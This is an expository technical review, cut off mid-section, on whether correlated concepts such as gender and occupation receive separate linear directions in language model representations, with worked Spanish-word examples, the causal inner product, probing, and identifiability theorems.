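# When correlated concepts receive separate linear directions in learned representations: the theoretical accounts

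## Correlated concepts and their directions in a language model

A language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given the text so far. Internally it turns words and passages into vectors, which often have a simple geometry. For example, the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly parallel to the step from "man" to "woman". The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that human-readable properties, or concepts, correspond to directions in this way. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 612 papers that had used the term by December 2025, up from 16 by the end of 2023. There is a lot of evidence for the weaker version of the hypothesis, that some concepts are directions. The strongest version, that every concept is a direction, is probably false, since some models place the days of the week on a circle.

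Gender and occupation are correlated in most text. Nurses are more often women than engineers are, but people also write about male nurses and female engineers. A model trained on such text might represent gender and occupation along separate directions, or it might have no direction that changes one without changing the other.

The difference matters to anyone who wants to remove a stereotype from a model and keep its knowledge of the language. In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) compared predictions based on factual gender ("woman", so "she") with predictions based on a stereotype ("nurse", so "she"). For each kind of prompt, they looked for the smallest circuit (sub-network) that recovers at least 80% of a model's behaviour. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit found on stereotyped prompts recovered all of the behaviour on one set of factual prompts. Switching off the neurons most relevant to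 the stereotype also sharply reduced correct factual predictions. These results are evidence that factual and stereotyped gender share components, but not that they share a direction, since the same neurons could in principle write two quantities along different vectors.

### The softmax model

The theories mostly concern the last step of the computation. A model's vocabulary consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model maps each context $x$ to a vector $f(x)$, the embedding, and holds for each token $y$ a vector $g(y)$, the unembedding. Both have $d$ coordinates. The probability of the next token is then

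$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(f(x)\cdot g(y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(f(x)\cdot g(y'))}$$

The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, a softmax model, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens but represents them with only 4,096 coordinates, so the tokens cannot each have their own axis.

The denominator is the same for every token, so it cancels when one probability is divided by another:

$$\log \frac{p(y_1 \mid x)}{p(y_0 \mid x)} = f(x)\cdot\big(g(y_1) - g(y_0)\big)$$

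The relative probability of two tokens depends on their unembeddings only through the difference between them. If the inner product on the right is 2.2, token $y_1$ is about nine times as likely as $y_0$. A claim about the tokens' relative probability is therefore also a claim about this difference vector, and most of the theory starts from this fact.

The formula covers only the layer just before the output. Lee and colleagues stress that theorems built on it don't guarantee anything about earlier layers. This limitation matters because experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network.

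### Concepts and counterfactual pairs

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) supplied the definitions that much of the later theory uses. It defines a concept variable as a latent (unobserved) variable that the context influences and that influences the output. The idea comes from *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2023), which studied image generators and treated a prompt as a probability distribution over concepts. For example, the prompt "a person" doesn't specify sex, so the distribution gives each sex some probability.

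*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) models next-token prediction using $m$ binary concepts, with a separate token for each combination of values. A context fixes some of the concepts and leaves the rest unknown. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open. The model then draws gender from its distribution given royalty, which determines whether the next token is "king" or "queen". The concepts may depend on one another, and a graph records which ones do.

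A counterfactual pair consists of two outputs that differ in the value of one concept only. For gender, the pairs include ("man", "woman") and ("king", "queen"). Write $Y(0)$ and $Y(1)$ for the two members of a pair. In the definition of Park and colleagues, a concept $W$ has an unembedding direction $\bar g_W$ if, for every pair,

$$g(Y(1)) - g(Y(0)) = \alpha\, \bar g_W \quad \text{with } \alpha > 0.$$

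The length $\alpha$ may vary from pair to pair. The direction and its sign may not.

Real models satisfy this only approximately. Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2. They estimated each concept's direction as the average difference between the words in its pairs, and checked each pair against an average that excluded it. For 26 concepts, the pairs lined up with the direction much better than randomly chosen word pairs did. The exception was the relation of a thing to its part, as in "bus" and "seats". The test for gender used only 11 pairs, partly because both words had to be single tokens. LLaMA-2 splits "princess" in two, so there is no vector $g(\text{princess})$ to subtract.

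*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) raises two other objections, that some concepts, such as truthfulness, have no natural word pairs, and that one pair can fit several concepts at once. The second objection is important for correlated concepts, as the Spanish example below illustrates.

Park and colleagues call two concepts $W$ and $Z$ causally separable if the output $Y(W=w, Z=z)$ is well defined for every combination of values. Gender and the choice between English and French are causally separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. The choice between English and French and the choice between English and Russian are not, because no word can be both French and Russian.

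This requirement is weak because it doesn't involve frequencies. Others use the same name for stronger requirements. Wang and colleagues require that the output split into separate parts, one for each concept, each generated without knowledge of the other. Species and sex fail this requirement for pictures of deer and humans, because male deer have antlers and men do not. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) requires that an intervention on one concept leave the distribution of the other unchanged. If being a woman makes someone more likely to become a nurse, gender and occupation fail that version, even though every combination has a word. The weak definition is the most useful of the three here because it distinguishes whether concepts can vary independently from whether they usually vary together.

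### Four Spanish words

Spanish marks gender on most names of occupations, which makes it convenient for an example with two concepts. Take gender (male or female) and occupation (engineer or nurse), treat the four words as single tokens, and suppose that whenever one of them occurs in a corpus the shares are these:

| | Nurse | Engineer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | *enfermera* 0.45 | *ingeniera* 0.05 | 0.50 |
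| Male | *enfermero* 0.05 | *ingeniero* 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

With female and nurse coded as 1, the correlation between the two concepts is

$$\frac{0.45 \times 0.45 - 0.05 \times 0.05}{\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}} = \frac{0.20}{0.25} = 0.8.$$

The words *enfermera*, *enfermero*, *ingeniera* and *ingeniero* all exist, so gender and occupation are causally separable. Gender has an unembedding direction if $g(\textit{enfermera}) - g(\textit{enfermero})$ and $g(\textit{ingeniera}) - g(\textit{ingeniero})$ point the same way. Occupation has one if $g(\textit{enfermera}) - g(\textit{ingeniera})$ and $g(\textit{enfermero}) - g(\textit{ingeniero})$ point the same way. When both conditions hold and the two directions differ, the four vectors are the corners of a parallelogram.

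The shares are invented, but the strength of the association is realistic. *Bias in Bios* (2019) collected 397,340 English biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations. *Balancing the Scales* (2024) counts 17,236 female and 1,735 male nurses in the dataset, and 1,089 female and 5,817 male software engineers. For those two occupations, the correlation between gender and occupation is about 0.73.

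The equal totals for men and women are less realistic. Derner, Sansalvador de la Fuente and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias*, found that words for people in four Spanish datasets were masculine four to six times as often as feminine, in part because the masculine plural also covers mixed groups. Scaling the female row down to a ratio of five to one lowers the correlation from 0.8 to 0.70, but the association between gender and occupation is unchanged as measured by the log-odds ratio. This is the logarithm of $p(1,1)\,p(0,0) / p(1,0)\,p(0,1)$, which is zero when two binary concepts are independent. Here it stays at $\log 81 \approx 4.4$ however far the female row is scaled down.

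In language models, how often a gender appears can also change separately from its association with occupations. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, asked successive versions of OLMo 3 for stories about workers of unstated gender. The training stages after the base model raised the odds of a female character to between 2.3 and 3.1 times those of the base model, but its occupational stereotypes persisted.

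The example makes two further simplifications. First, "gender" refers only to the gender of the person, although Spanish also assigns gender to objects (*luna*, the moon, is feminine). Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, describe how the grammatical and social signals mix in a model's vectors. Second, the example treats each of the four words as whole, but real tokenisers may split them. Eluz, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Training Data Distribution and Subword Tokenization*, found that translation systems tend to split female and counter-stereotypical forms into more pieces, probably because those forms are rarer.

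Word pairs that differ in gender can also differ in frequency. Changing *enfermero* to *enfermera* replaces a rare word with a common one, while changing *ingeniero* to *ingeniera* replaces a common word with a rare one. Park and colleagues found directions for 26 concepts in LLaMA-2, including word frequency. Any part of the vectors that tracks frequency would thus make the difference vectors for these two pairs less similar.

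### Four meanings of "correlated"

People who call gender and occupation correlated usually mean the marginal correlation shown in the table, which is the dependence over the whole corpus with all contexts pooled. Researchers often look for a concept with a linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to the embeddings. Marginal correlation can make a probe mix two concepts even if the model represents them separately, so a mixed probe does not establish that the model mixes them too. In the example, a probe for gender that picked up only occupation would still be right 90% of the time. Park and colleagues make the same point about French text that is mostly about men. A probe for French could pick up information about gender, but the unembedding direction would not, because it comes from pairs that hold gender fixed.

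Conditional dependence is the dependence between the concepts that remains once the context is given, and the table does not determine it. Suppose the corpus has two equally common contexts. In the first, perhaps a page about a hospital ward with mostly female staff, the next word names a woman with probability 0.947 and a nurse with probability 0.947, independently of each other. In the second, both probabilities are 0.053. Within each context the log-odds ratio is zero, but pooling the two contexts gives shares of 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45, as in the table. Suppose instead that every context has the table's proportions. The pooled shares are the same, but the log-odds ratio within each context is 4.4. A softmax model learns $p(y \mid x)$ for each context, so it must learn different distributions from the two corpora.

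Dependence over the vocabulary means that a word's gender is informative about its occupation when every token is equally likely to be drawn, regardless of how often it appears in text. Each of the four Spanish words counts once, so the correlation is zero. Park and colleagues rely on an independence assumption of this type to choose their causal inner product, a way of measuring angles between concepts. They say in a footnote that the assumption concerns words sampled from the vocabulary, not from natural text, where causally separable concepts may well be correlated. A corpus correlation of 0.8 therefore does not contradict their assumption. The corpus can still affect whether the assumption holds, though, because tokenisers learn their vocabularies from text. If *ingeniera* were rare enough for the tokeniser to split it, the remaining three words would have a correlation of 0.5.

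Finally, some combinations may never occur. The support of the data is the set of combinations with non-zero probability, however small, and a stronger correlation does not necessarily mean that more combinations are missing. If the two counter-stereotypical words had shares of 0.001 each and the other two 0.499, the correlation would be 0.996 with all four combinations still present. If we instead keep the original shares but give *ingeniera*'s share to *ingeniero*, the correlation is only 0.90, but the corpus no longer has any example of a female engineer. If we remove *enfermero* as well, gender and occupation become one variable in the data. Support also differs from causal separability, since a word can be well defined in Spanish but absent from a given corpus. Jiang and colleagues assume for most of their theorems that every combination and every kind of context appears in training,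 and they examine gaps only by simulation.

In the example, the correlation between gender and occupation is 0.8 over the corpus and zero over the vocabulary. Every combination of the two occurs, and the dependence within a context could be anything from none to strong. Which of these kinds of dependence, if any, prevents the two concepts from having separate directions, and how?

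## What it means for two concept directions to be separate

Whether correlation can keep two concepts from having separate directions depends on what "separate" means. Researchers use the word for at least five properties. Roughly from weakest to strongest, they are:

1. Each concept is linearly decodable. For gender, a straight line (or a flat surface, in more dimensions) has all the women on one side and all the men on the other.
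2. Each concept has one shared direction. The step from male to female points the same way for nurses as for engineers.
3. The representation is additive, meaning that it is a constant plus one vector for the gender and one for the occupation.
4. The two directions are linearly independent, which for two directions means only that they don't lie along the same line.
5. The two directions are orthogonal (at right angles).

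Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, formally define the first three. Park and colleagues' definition requires only a shared direction, while others require more. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalises the linear representation hypothesis as additivity, where a hidden state is the sum of one vector per concept.

### Four points in the plane

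Two coordinates are enough to show that these properties differ. The table shows five arrangements of the four Spanish words. Parallelism is the cosine of the angle between a concept's two steps. For gender, these are the steps from *enfermero* to *enfermera* and from *ingeniero* to *ingeniera*.

| Arrangement | *ingeniero* | *ingeniera* | *enfermero* | *enfermera* | Gender parallelism | Occupation parallelism |
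|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed square | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | −1 | 0 |
| Trapezium | (0, −1) | (1, −4) | (0, 1) | (1, 4) | −0.8 | 1 |
| Line | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (3, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Slanted parallelogram | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (3, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Square | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

In the crossed square, the men are at opposite corners and so are the women. No line separates the men from the women, so gender is not linearly decodable.

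Both concepts are decodable in the trapezium, since the horizontal coordinate gives gender and the sign of the vertical coordinate gives occupation. But the step from male to female is (1, 3) for nurses and (1, −3) for engineers, so a gender direction estimated from nurses would get every engineer's gender backwards. Occupation has a shared direction, because the step from engineer to nurse is straight up for both genders, although it is four times as long for women as for men.

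For two binary concepts, unequal steps of this kind are impossible if each concept has a shared direction and the two directions are independent. The path from *ingeniero* to *enfermera* ends at the same point whether it goes through *ingeniera* or *enfermero*. If the two gender steps differed in length, a non-zero multiple of the gender direction would have to equal a multiple of the occupation direction, but independent directions have no non-zero multiple in common. The steps must therefore match, so the four points form a parallelogram and the concepts combine additively.

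The line is why the list is only roughly in order. It is additive, with a gender step of 1 and an occupation step of 2, but the two steps are not independent, because two gender steps make the same movement as one occupation step. No threshold separates the men (at 0 and 2) from the women (at 1 and 3), so additivity without independence doesn't guarantee that gender is linearly decodable.

The slanted parallelogram and the square are both additive with independent directions. They differ only in the angle between the directions, which is about 27 degrees in the parallelogram and 90 degrees in the square.

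Trained networks can resemble the trapezium. Sonthalia and colleagues tested 46 image models on concepts such as the step from two to three, shown as dots, fingers, handwritten digits or spheres. They counted a direction as detectable if it did better than random pairs of images. Every model had a detectable direction for that step within each kind of image, but even by this lenient standard, the direction carried over between kinds in only 46.9% of comparisons.

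### The interaction term

Parallelism below 1 has a simple source. Let $s = +1$ for female and $-1$ for male, and $t = +1$ for nurse and $-1$ for engineer. Any four vectors can then take the form

$$r(s,t) = m + s\,a + t\,b + st\,c.$$

Here $m$ is the mean of the four vectors, $a$ is the gender part, $b$ is the occupation part and $c$ is the interaction term. The representation is additive exactly when $c = 0$. The step from male to female is $2(a+c)$ for nurses and $2(a-c)$ for engineers, so the parallelism of gender is

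$$\frac{(a+c)\cdot(a-c)}{\|a+c\|\,\|a-c\|} = \frac{\|a\|^2-\|c\|^2}{\|a+c\|\,\|a-c\|}.$$

If $a$ and $c$ are orthogonal, both lengths in the denominator equal $\sqrt{\|a\|^2+\|c\|^2}$, and the expression becomes

$$\text{parallelism} = \frac{1-v}{1+v}, \qquad v = \frac{\|c\|^2}{\|a\|^2}.$$

*How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) uses this formula for shapes and colours, assuming that all the parts are orthogonal to one another. The ratio $v$ compares squared lengths, so an interaction term half as long as the gender part gives $v = 0.25$ and a parallelism of 0.6. The parallelism is 0 when the two are equally long and negative when the interaction term is longer. In the trapezium, $a = (0.5, 0)$ and $c = (0, 1.5)$, so $v = 9$ and the parallelism is −0.8, as in the table.

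The formula can give the wrong value when the orthogonality assumption fails. In the trapezium, the occupation part is (0, 2.5), which is parallel to the interaction term, so the formula would give occupation a parallelism of about 0.47 instead of its true value of 1.

Both concepts share one interaction term, so it lowers parallelism more for the concept with the shorter vector. Suppose the occupation, gender and interaction terms are orthogonal, the gender term is as long as the interaction term, and the occupation term is four times as long. Then occupation has a parallelism of 0.88 and gender has a parallelism of 0. A weakly represented concept could therefore lack a shared direction even when a stronger concept with the same interaction term is close to having one.

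Parallelism also predicts how well a linear probe transfers. Yang and colleagues consider a probe that takes its direction from one group and is then tested on another, with the scores centred on the new group. If the scores are roughly normal, the error rate is approximately

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\|u\|}{2\sigma}\times\text{parallelism}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $u$ is the concept's step in the new group and $\sigma$ is the spread of the scores there. Suppose a gender probe comes from nurses, and the step for engineers is four times the spread. The probe would misclassify 2.3% of engineers at a parallelism of 1, 11.5% at 0.6, and half of them at 0.

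### Angles depend on the coordinates

A softmax model's probabilities depend only on the inner products $f(x)\cdot g(y)$. Multiply every unembedding by an invertible matrix $A$ and every embedding by the inverse transpose $A^{-\top}$, and nothing changes:

$$(A^{-\top}f(x))\cdot(A\,g(y)) = f(x)\cdot g(y).$$

For example, take the four points of the slanted parallelogram as unembeddings, and let

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1 & -2\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

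This matrix leaves the gender step at (1, 0) and moves the occupation step from (2, 1) to (0, 1), which turns the parallelogram into the square. With the matching change to the embeddings, the model makes exactly the same predictions, so the prediction loss is the same whether the angle between the two steps is 27 or 90 degrees.

Such a change preserves decodability, shared directions, additivity and linear independence, but not orthogonality. It preserves parallelism only when the parallelism is exactly 1 or −1. For example, dividing the trapezium's vertical coordinates by three and multiplying those of the embeddings by three raises the parallelism of gender from −0.8 to 0. Using ten instead of three raises it to 0.83. The same probabilities are compatible with any parallelism strictly between −1 and 1.

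The probabilities could therefore determine, at most, whether the representation is additive with independent directions. A measured parallelism of 0.6 depends on the particular coordinates that training arrived at as well as on the data.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) generalize this point in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. They argue that the hypothesis is a family of claims, and that each claim must specify which changes of coordinates count as leaving the representation the same. (A group action is such a set of changes and the way they apply.) Any invertible linear map preserves ranks and spans, but only rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling preserve cosines and orthogonality, and rescaling changes lengths. In standard attention layers, any invertible change to a head's query vectors, with a compensating change to its key vectors, leaves the model's output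 unchanged. Angles measured among those vectors are therefore not properties of the function the model computes.

Yao and colleagues accept that the angles between concept directions are real facts about a particular trained network, but they want evidence that the angles recur across training runs before anyone attributes them to something more general.

### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues deal with this freedom by choosing an inner product that suits the concepts. A causal inner product has the form $\langle u, w\rangle_C = u^\top M w$, with $M$ symmetric and positive definite, and gives zero for the directions of any two causally separable concepts. For the slanted parallelogram, one such choice is

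$$M = \begin{pmatrix}1 & -2\\ -2 & 5\end{pmatrix},$$

under which (1, 0) and (2, 1) are orthogonal. Causally separable concepts are thus orthogonal by definition, and the empirical question is whether one matrix can achieve this for all of them at once.

Finding $M$ directly would require the directions of a very large number of concepts. Park and colleagues instead estimate it from the vocabulary. Each concept $W$ has an embedding direction $\bar f_W$, which raises the odds of that concept and leaves causally separable ones alone. Its inner product with a word's unembedding is a reading of the concept for that word. The central premise is that the readings for two causally separable concepts are uncorrelated over words drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. Suppose also that a causal inner product exists, and that the space has a basis made of the directions of mutually separable concepts.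 Then the covariance matrix of the unembeddings determines $M$ up to one free scale factor per dimension. Park and colleagues have no principle for choosing these factors. They set them all to 1, which gives

$$M = \mathrm{Cov}(g)^{-1}.$$

This amounts to whitening, a rescaling that gives the unembeddings the same spread in every direction. It works in the example because, when the four words are weighted equally, the inverse covariance of the slanted parallelogram is four times the matrix $M$ above.

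If the premise fails, the estimate is wrong in a predictable way. Take the case in which the tokeniser splits *ingeniera*, which leaves a correlation of 0.5 over the vocabulary. With the other three words placed as in the square, the inverse covariance is

$$\begin{pmatrix}6 & -3\\ -3 & 6\end{pmatrix}.$$

Under this inner product, the gender and occupation directions have a cosine of −0.5. In the plane, the cosine is always minus the correlation. Weighting all four words by their shares of the corpus, instead of equally, would make the cosine −0.8. The error also affects interventions. Under the three-word estimate, the embedding direction for gender is (6, −3), so adding it to a context would favour women over men, but also engineers over nurses.

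Park and colleagues checked the premise in LLaMA-2 by plotting the gender readings of all 32,000 tokens against their English-versus-French readings, and found no correlation. But they computed the embedding directions as $\mathrm{Cov}(g)^{-1}\bar g_W$, which makes the covariance between the two sets of readings algebraically equal to the estimated causal inner product of the two concepts. The lack of correlation therefore follows from the finding that the directions are orthogonal, and the plot isn't an independent test of the premise.

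In LLaMA-2, most pairs among the 27 concepts were nearly orthogonal under the estimated inner product. Most causally separable pairs were also nearly orthogonal under the ordinary inner product, but word frequency overlapped with many other concepts, an overlap that went away under the estimated one. In Gemma-2B, only the estimated inner product gave a sensible pattern.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that whitening in a high-dimensional space makes almost everything nearly orthogonal. In Gemma-2B, the whitened vectors for joy and sadness were close to orthogonal, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Categories made of random objects also showed this near-orthogonality, as did random, untrained unembeddings. In Gemma-2B's 2,048-dimensional space, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.02 in magnitude.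 A cosine near zero is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to separate two concepts.

Overlaps between directions are more informative. *When Language Representations Interact* applied the same inner product to 28 contrasts between pairs of European languages in three models. Most contrasts with no language in common were nearly orthogonal, but the remaining overlaps tended to reflect how similar the languages were, which chance would not explain.

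### Representing vectors and probing vectors

In the slanted parallelogram, changing gender moves the point by (1, 0). A gender probe's output must stay the same when the point moves along the occupation step (2, 1), so the probe vector must be a multiple of (1, −2). The cosine between the gender step and the probe vector is 0.45. If the occupation step were (10, 1), the cosine would be 0.1.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, assign a feature's representing vector and its probe vector to different hypotheses. Under linear representation, the model's activations are a sum $\sum_i z_i a_i$, where $z_i$ is the value of feature $i$ and $a_i$ is its representing vector. Under linear accessibility, each feature also has a probe vector $b_i$ whose inner product with the activations recovers $z_i$ to within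 a small error. When few features are active at once, this requires $b_i\cdot a_i$ to be close to 1 and $b_i\cdot a_j$ to be close to 0 for every other feature $j$, but the representing vectors don't have to be orthogonal to one another.

Garg and colleagues prove that the gap can be extreme. They start from nearly orthogonal unit vectors $c_i$, $a^*$ and $b^*$, and set

$$a_i = c_i + \lambda a^*, \qquad b_i = c_i + \lambda b^*.$$

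With $\lambda = 3$, a feature's representing vector and its probe vector have a cosine of about 0.1, while the representing vectors of any two features have a cosine of about 0.9. If the $c_i$, $a^*$ and $b^*$ are close enough to orthogonal, linear probes still recover every feature accurately. The construction relies on long vectors, which here have a length of about 3.2. If all the lengths are close to 1 and the recovery error is small, each feature's two vectors must nearly coincide, and the vectors of different features must be nearly orthogonal.

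The softmax model has the same two kinds of vector. The unembedding direction of gender is a representing vector for the words, and the embedding direction of gender is a probe vector for them. The probe vector's inner product is positive with the unembedding direction of gender and zero with that of every concept causally separable from gender. The causal inner product converts one kind of vector into the other. In the slanted parallelogram, multiplying the representing vector (1, 0) by $M$ gives the probe vector (1, −2). Yao and colleagues show that this conversion requires an inner product, because a change of coordinates multiplies representing vectors by $A$ but probe vectors by $A^{-\top}$.

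In practice, too, a probe's weights can differ greatly from the direction that its output tracks in the data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared the two for 150 probes that classified hidden states as "recovering" or "failed", across 25 tasks, three layers and two models. The median cosine between them was 0.30 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The direction tracked by the output was almost identical to the difference between the average states of the two classes, with a median cosine of 0.99. The weights also varied more than the direction did when the probe was trained on different questions.

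*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) gives a reason for this. When another feature's direction is not orthogonal to the target's, logistic regression tilts the probe away from the target's direction to reduce interference. The paper suggests using the difference between the class averages instead, but when concepts are correlated, that difference also points away from the target's direction. In the example corpus, 90% of the words for women name nurses, but only 10% of the words for men do. In the square, the average woman minus the average man is (1, 0.8), which is 39 degrees away from the true gender direction. Averaging the differences within counterfactual pairs avoids this error.

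Some definitions of entanglement don't distinguish between a model's representation of concepts and an estimate of that representation. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) calls concepts entangled when their estimated vectors, each trained in isolation, point in similar directions. By this measure, "beard" and "mustache" are entangled in an image model, which the paper attributes to how often they appear together in the dataset. The model could still have an independent direction for each concept.

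### Specifying the claim

Lee and colleagues propose a definition under which any claim that a feature is linearly represented must name the model, the layer, the feature and the distribution of inputs. The definition also distinguishes whether a linear representation has formed from whether the model uses it. It has formed if some linear map predicts the feature with an average loss below a stated tolerance. The model uses it if intervening on the representation produces the corresponding change in the output.

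When concepts are correlated, whether a layer counts as linearly representing one of them can depend on the input distribution and the error tolerance. A layer that stores only occupation would count as linearly representing gender at a tolerance of 10% if the inputs had the same proportions as the example corpus. On a test set with equal numbers of all four combinations of gender and occupation, guessing gender from occupation would be wrong half the time.

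A balanced test set removes this false positive, but it still tests only whether gender can be decoded. The definition treats one feature at a time, so the trapezium would satisfy it for both gender and occupation. Ruling out the trapezium requires measuring the gender step separately for nurses and engineers and comparing the two.

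## Why unlabelled data cannot single out the concepts

Comparing the gender step for nurses with the gender step for engineers requires labels, because somebody has to decide which words are female and which name nurses. Before focusing on language models, researchers asked whether a learner given only unlabelled data could recover the factors behind images or sound recordings, such as an object's size and colour. It can't without further assumptions, even when the factors are independent. When the factors are correlated, one common type of model fits the data better if it mixes them.

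### Grades of identifiability

These theories describe the data with a generative model, which draws latent factors $z$ from a distribution called the prior and turns them into an observation $x$ using a function called the decoder. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) calls a model identifiable if different parameter settings always give different distributions of observations. A model of a biased coin is identifiable, since the long-run share of heads gives the bias. But suppose a program draws a number from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and outputs heads if the number is positive. The share of heads depends only on $\mu/\sigma$, so no number of outputs can distinguish $\mu = \sigma = 1$ from $\mu = \sigma = 2$.

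A better algorithm doesn't help either, because identifiability is a property of the model. Few useful models are identifiable in the strict sense, so theorems usually state which differences between the learned factors and the true ones remain possible. There are three main grades:

| Identifiable up to | The learned coordinates are | Effect on concept directions |
|---|---|---|
| Any smooth invertible map | a bent and stretched version of the true factors | A concept's step can point in different directions in different places |
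| An invertible linear map | fixed mixtures of the true factors | Each concept keeps one direction, which need not lie along an axis |
| Order and scale | the true factors, reordered and rescaled | Each concept has its own axis |

Nonlinear models rarely reach the last grade exactly. If two factors are independent, any function of one is also independent of any function of the other, so the learned version of a factor may stretch it unevenly. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) removes this ambiguity by assuming that concepts map linearly to the observations.

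At the linear grade, where the representation is known only up to an invertible linear change of coordinates, concepts can still have separate directions, because such a change keeps separate directions separate. But the learner can't tell which directions are the concepts, so any choice of axes is a convention. *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) describes two such conventions. One requires the coordinates to be uncorrelated and have unit variance, so correlated concepts can never be its axes. The other requires only unit variance.

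### Rotating two independent factors

Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be independent factors, each with a standard Gaussian distribution, and define

$$u = \frac{s_1+s_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad v = \frac{s_1-s_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

The joint density of $s_1$ and $s_2$ depends only on $s_1^2+s_2^2$, which equals $u^2+v^2$, so $u$ and $v$ are also independent standard Gaussians. If one decoder makes images from $s_1$ and $s_2$, a second decoder can take $u$ and $v$, convert them back into $s_1$ and $s_2$, and then apply the first decoder. The two models produce the same distribution of images, but raising $u$ by 1 in the second model raises both original factors by 0.71.

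Rotating by any other angle also leaves the Gaussian distribution unchanged, even if the angle depends on the distance from the origin. A varying angle twists straight lines into spirals, so the learned coordinates don't even preserve the directions of the factors.

Gaussian factors are a special case when the decoder is linear. Independent component analysis (ICA) separates mixed signals, such as the voices at a noisy party, into their sources. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) explains that linear ICA can recover the sources up to order and scale if at most one of them is Gaussian. This works because a mixture of independent sources tends to be closer to Gaussian than the sources are, so the least Gaussian combinations are the sources themselves.

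Nonlinear mixing removes this advantage. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that there are always infinitely many solutions if nothing limits the mixing functions. Their result generalizes a construction that Darmois published in 1952. Take two observed variables $x_1$ and $x_2$, and replace $x_2$ by its rank among cases with the same $x_1$:

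$$g(x_1,x_2) = P(X_2 \le x_2 \mid X_1 = x_1).$$

This rank is spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the value of $x_1$, so it is independent of $x_1$. The same procedure works starting from any smooth mixture of the two variables instead of $x_1$. Almost any variable can therefore pass as an independent component. Gresele and colleagues point out that the procedure produces independent components even when the true sources are dependent.

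### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, gave the problem its best-known form in deep learning. They call a representation disentangled if changing one true factor changes only one coordinate of the representation. They prove that when two or more independent factors $z$ have a joint density, there are infinitely many invertible maps $h$ such that $h(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, even though every coordinate of $h(z)$ depends on every coordinate of $z$ almost everywhere.

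The proof constructs $h$ in four steps:

1. Replace each factor by its cumulative probability, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Apply the inverse of the Gaussian cumulative distribution, which makes each factor a standard Gaussian.
3. Rotate the result, using an orthogonal matrix with no zero entries.
4. Undo the second step and then the first.

The rotation mixes all the factors but leaves them independent standard Gaussians, so the last step restores their original distributions. For example, if two factors are already uniform and the rotation is the map from $s_1, s_2$ to $u, v$ above, the point (0.5, 0.5) stays where it is, while (0.9, 0.5) moves to (0.82, 0.82), so raising the first factor alone raises both coordinates.

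Suppose a learner finds a representation that is disentangled with respect to $z$. A second generative model, with factors $h(z)$, produces the same data, and the representation is entangled with respect to $h(z)$. The learner can't determine from the data which model produced them, so it can't establish that it has separated the right factors.

The theorem has three main premises. The learner has only independent draws of $x$, with no labels or other side information. The factors are independent. The decoder can be any function, so it can absorb the map $h$.

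Dropping the premise that the factors are independent doesn't help. Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result for dependent factors, and Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) proved one in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* for any prior that doesn't depend on an observed variable. They convert the factors to independent Gaussians, rotate them and convert them back. For example, let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be standard Gaussian factors with a correlation of 0.8. Keep $c_1$, and replace $c_2$ with $1.6c_1 - c_2$. The new variable has variance $2.56 + 1 - 2.56 = 1$, and its correlation with $c_1$ is $1.6 - 0.8 = 0.8$. The new pair has the same distribution as the old one, so even a learner that knew the correlation in advance couldn't tell which pair was the true one.

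### What correlation adds

All the alternatives so far fit the data equally well. But if the model has a fixed prior with independent factors, as most variational autoencoders (VAEs) do, correlation between the concepts makes some alternatives fit better than others. A VAE consists of two networks, an encoder that compresses each image to a few latent coordinates and a decoder that reconstructs the image from them. It is trained to maximize a lower bound on the likelihood of the data.

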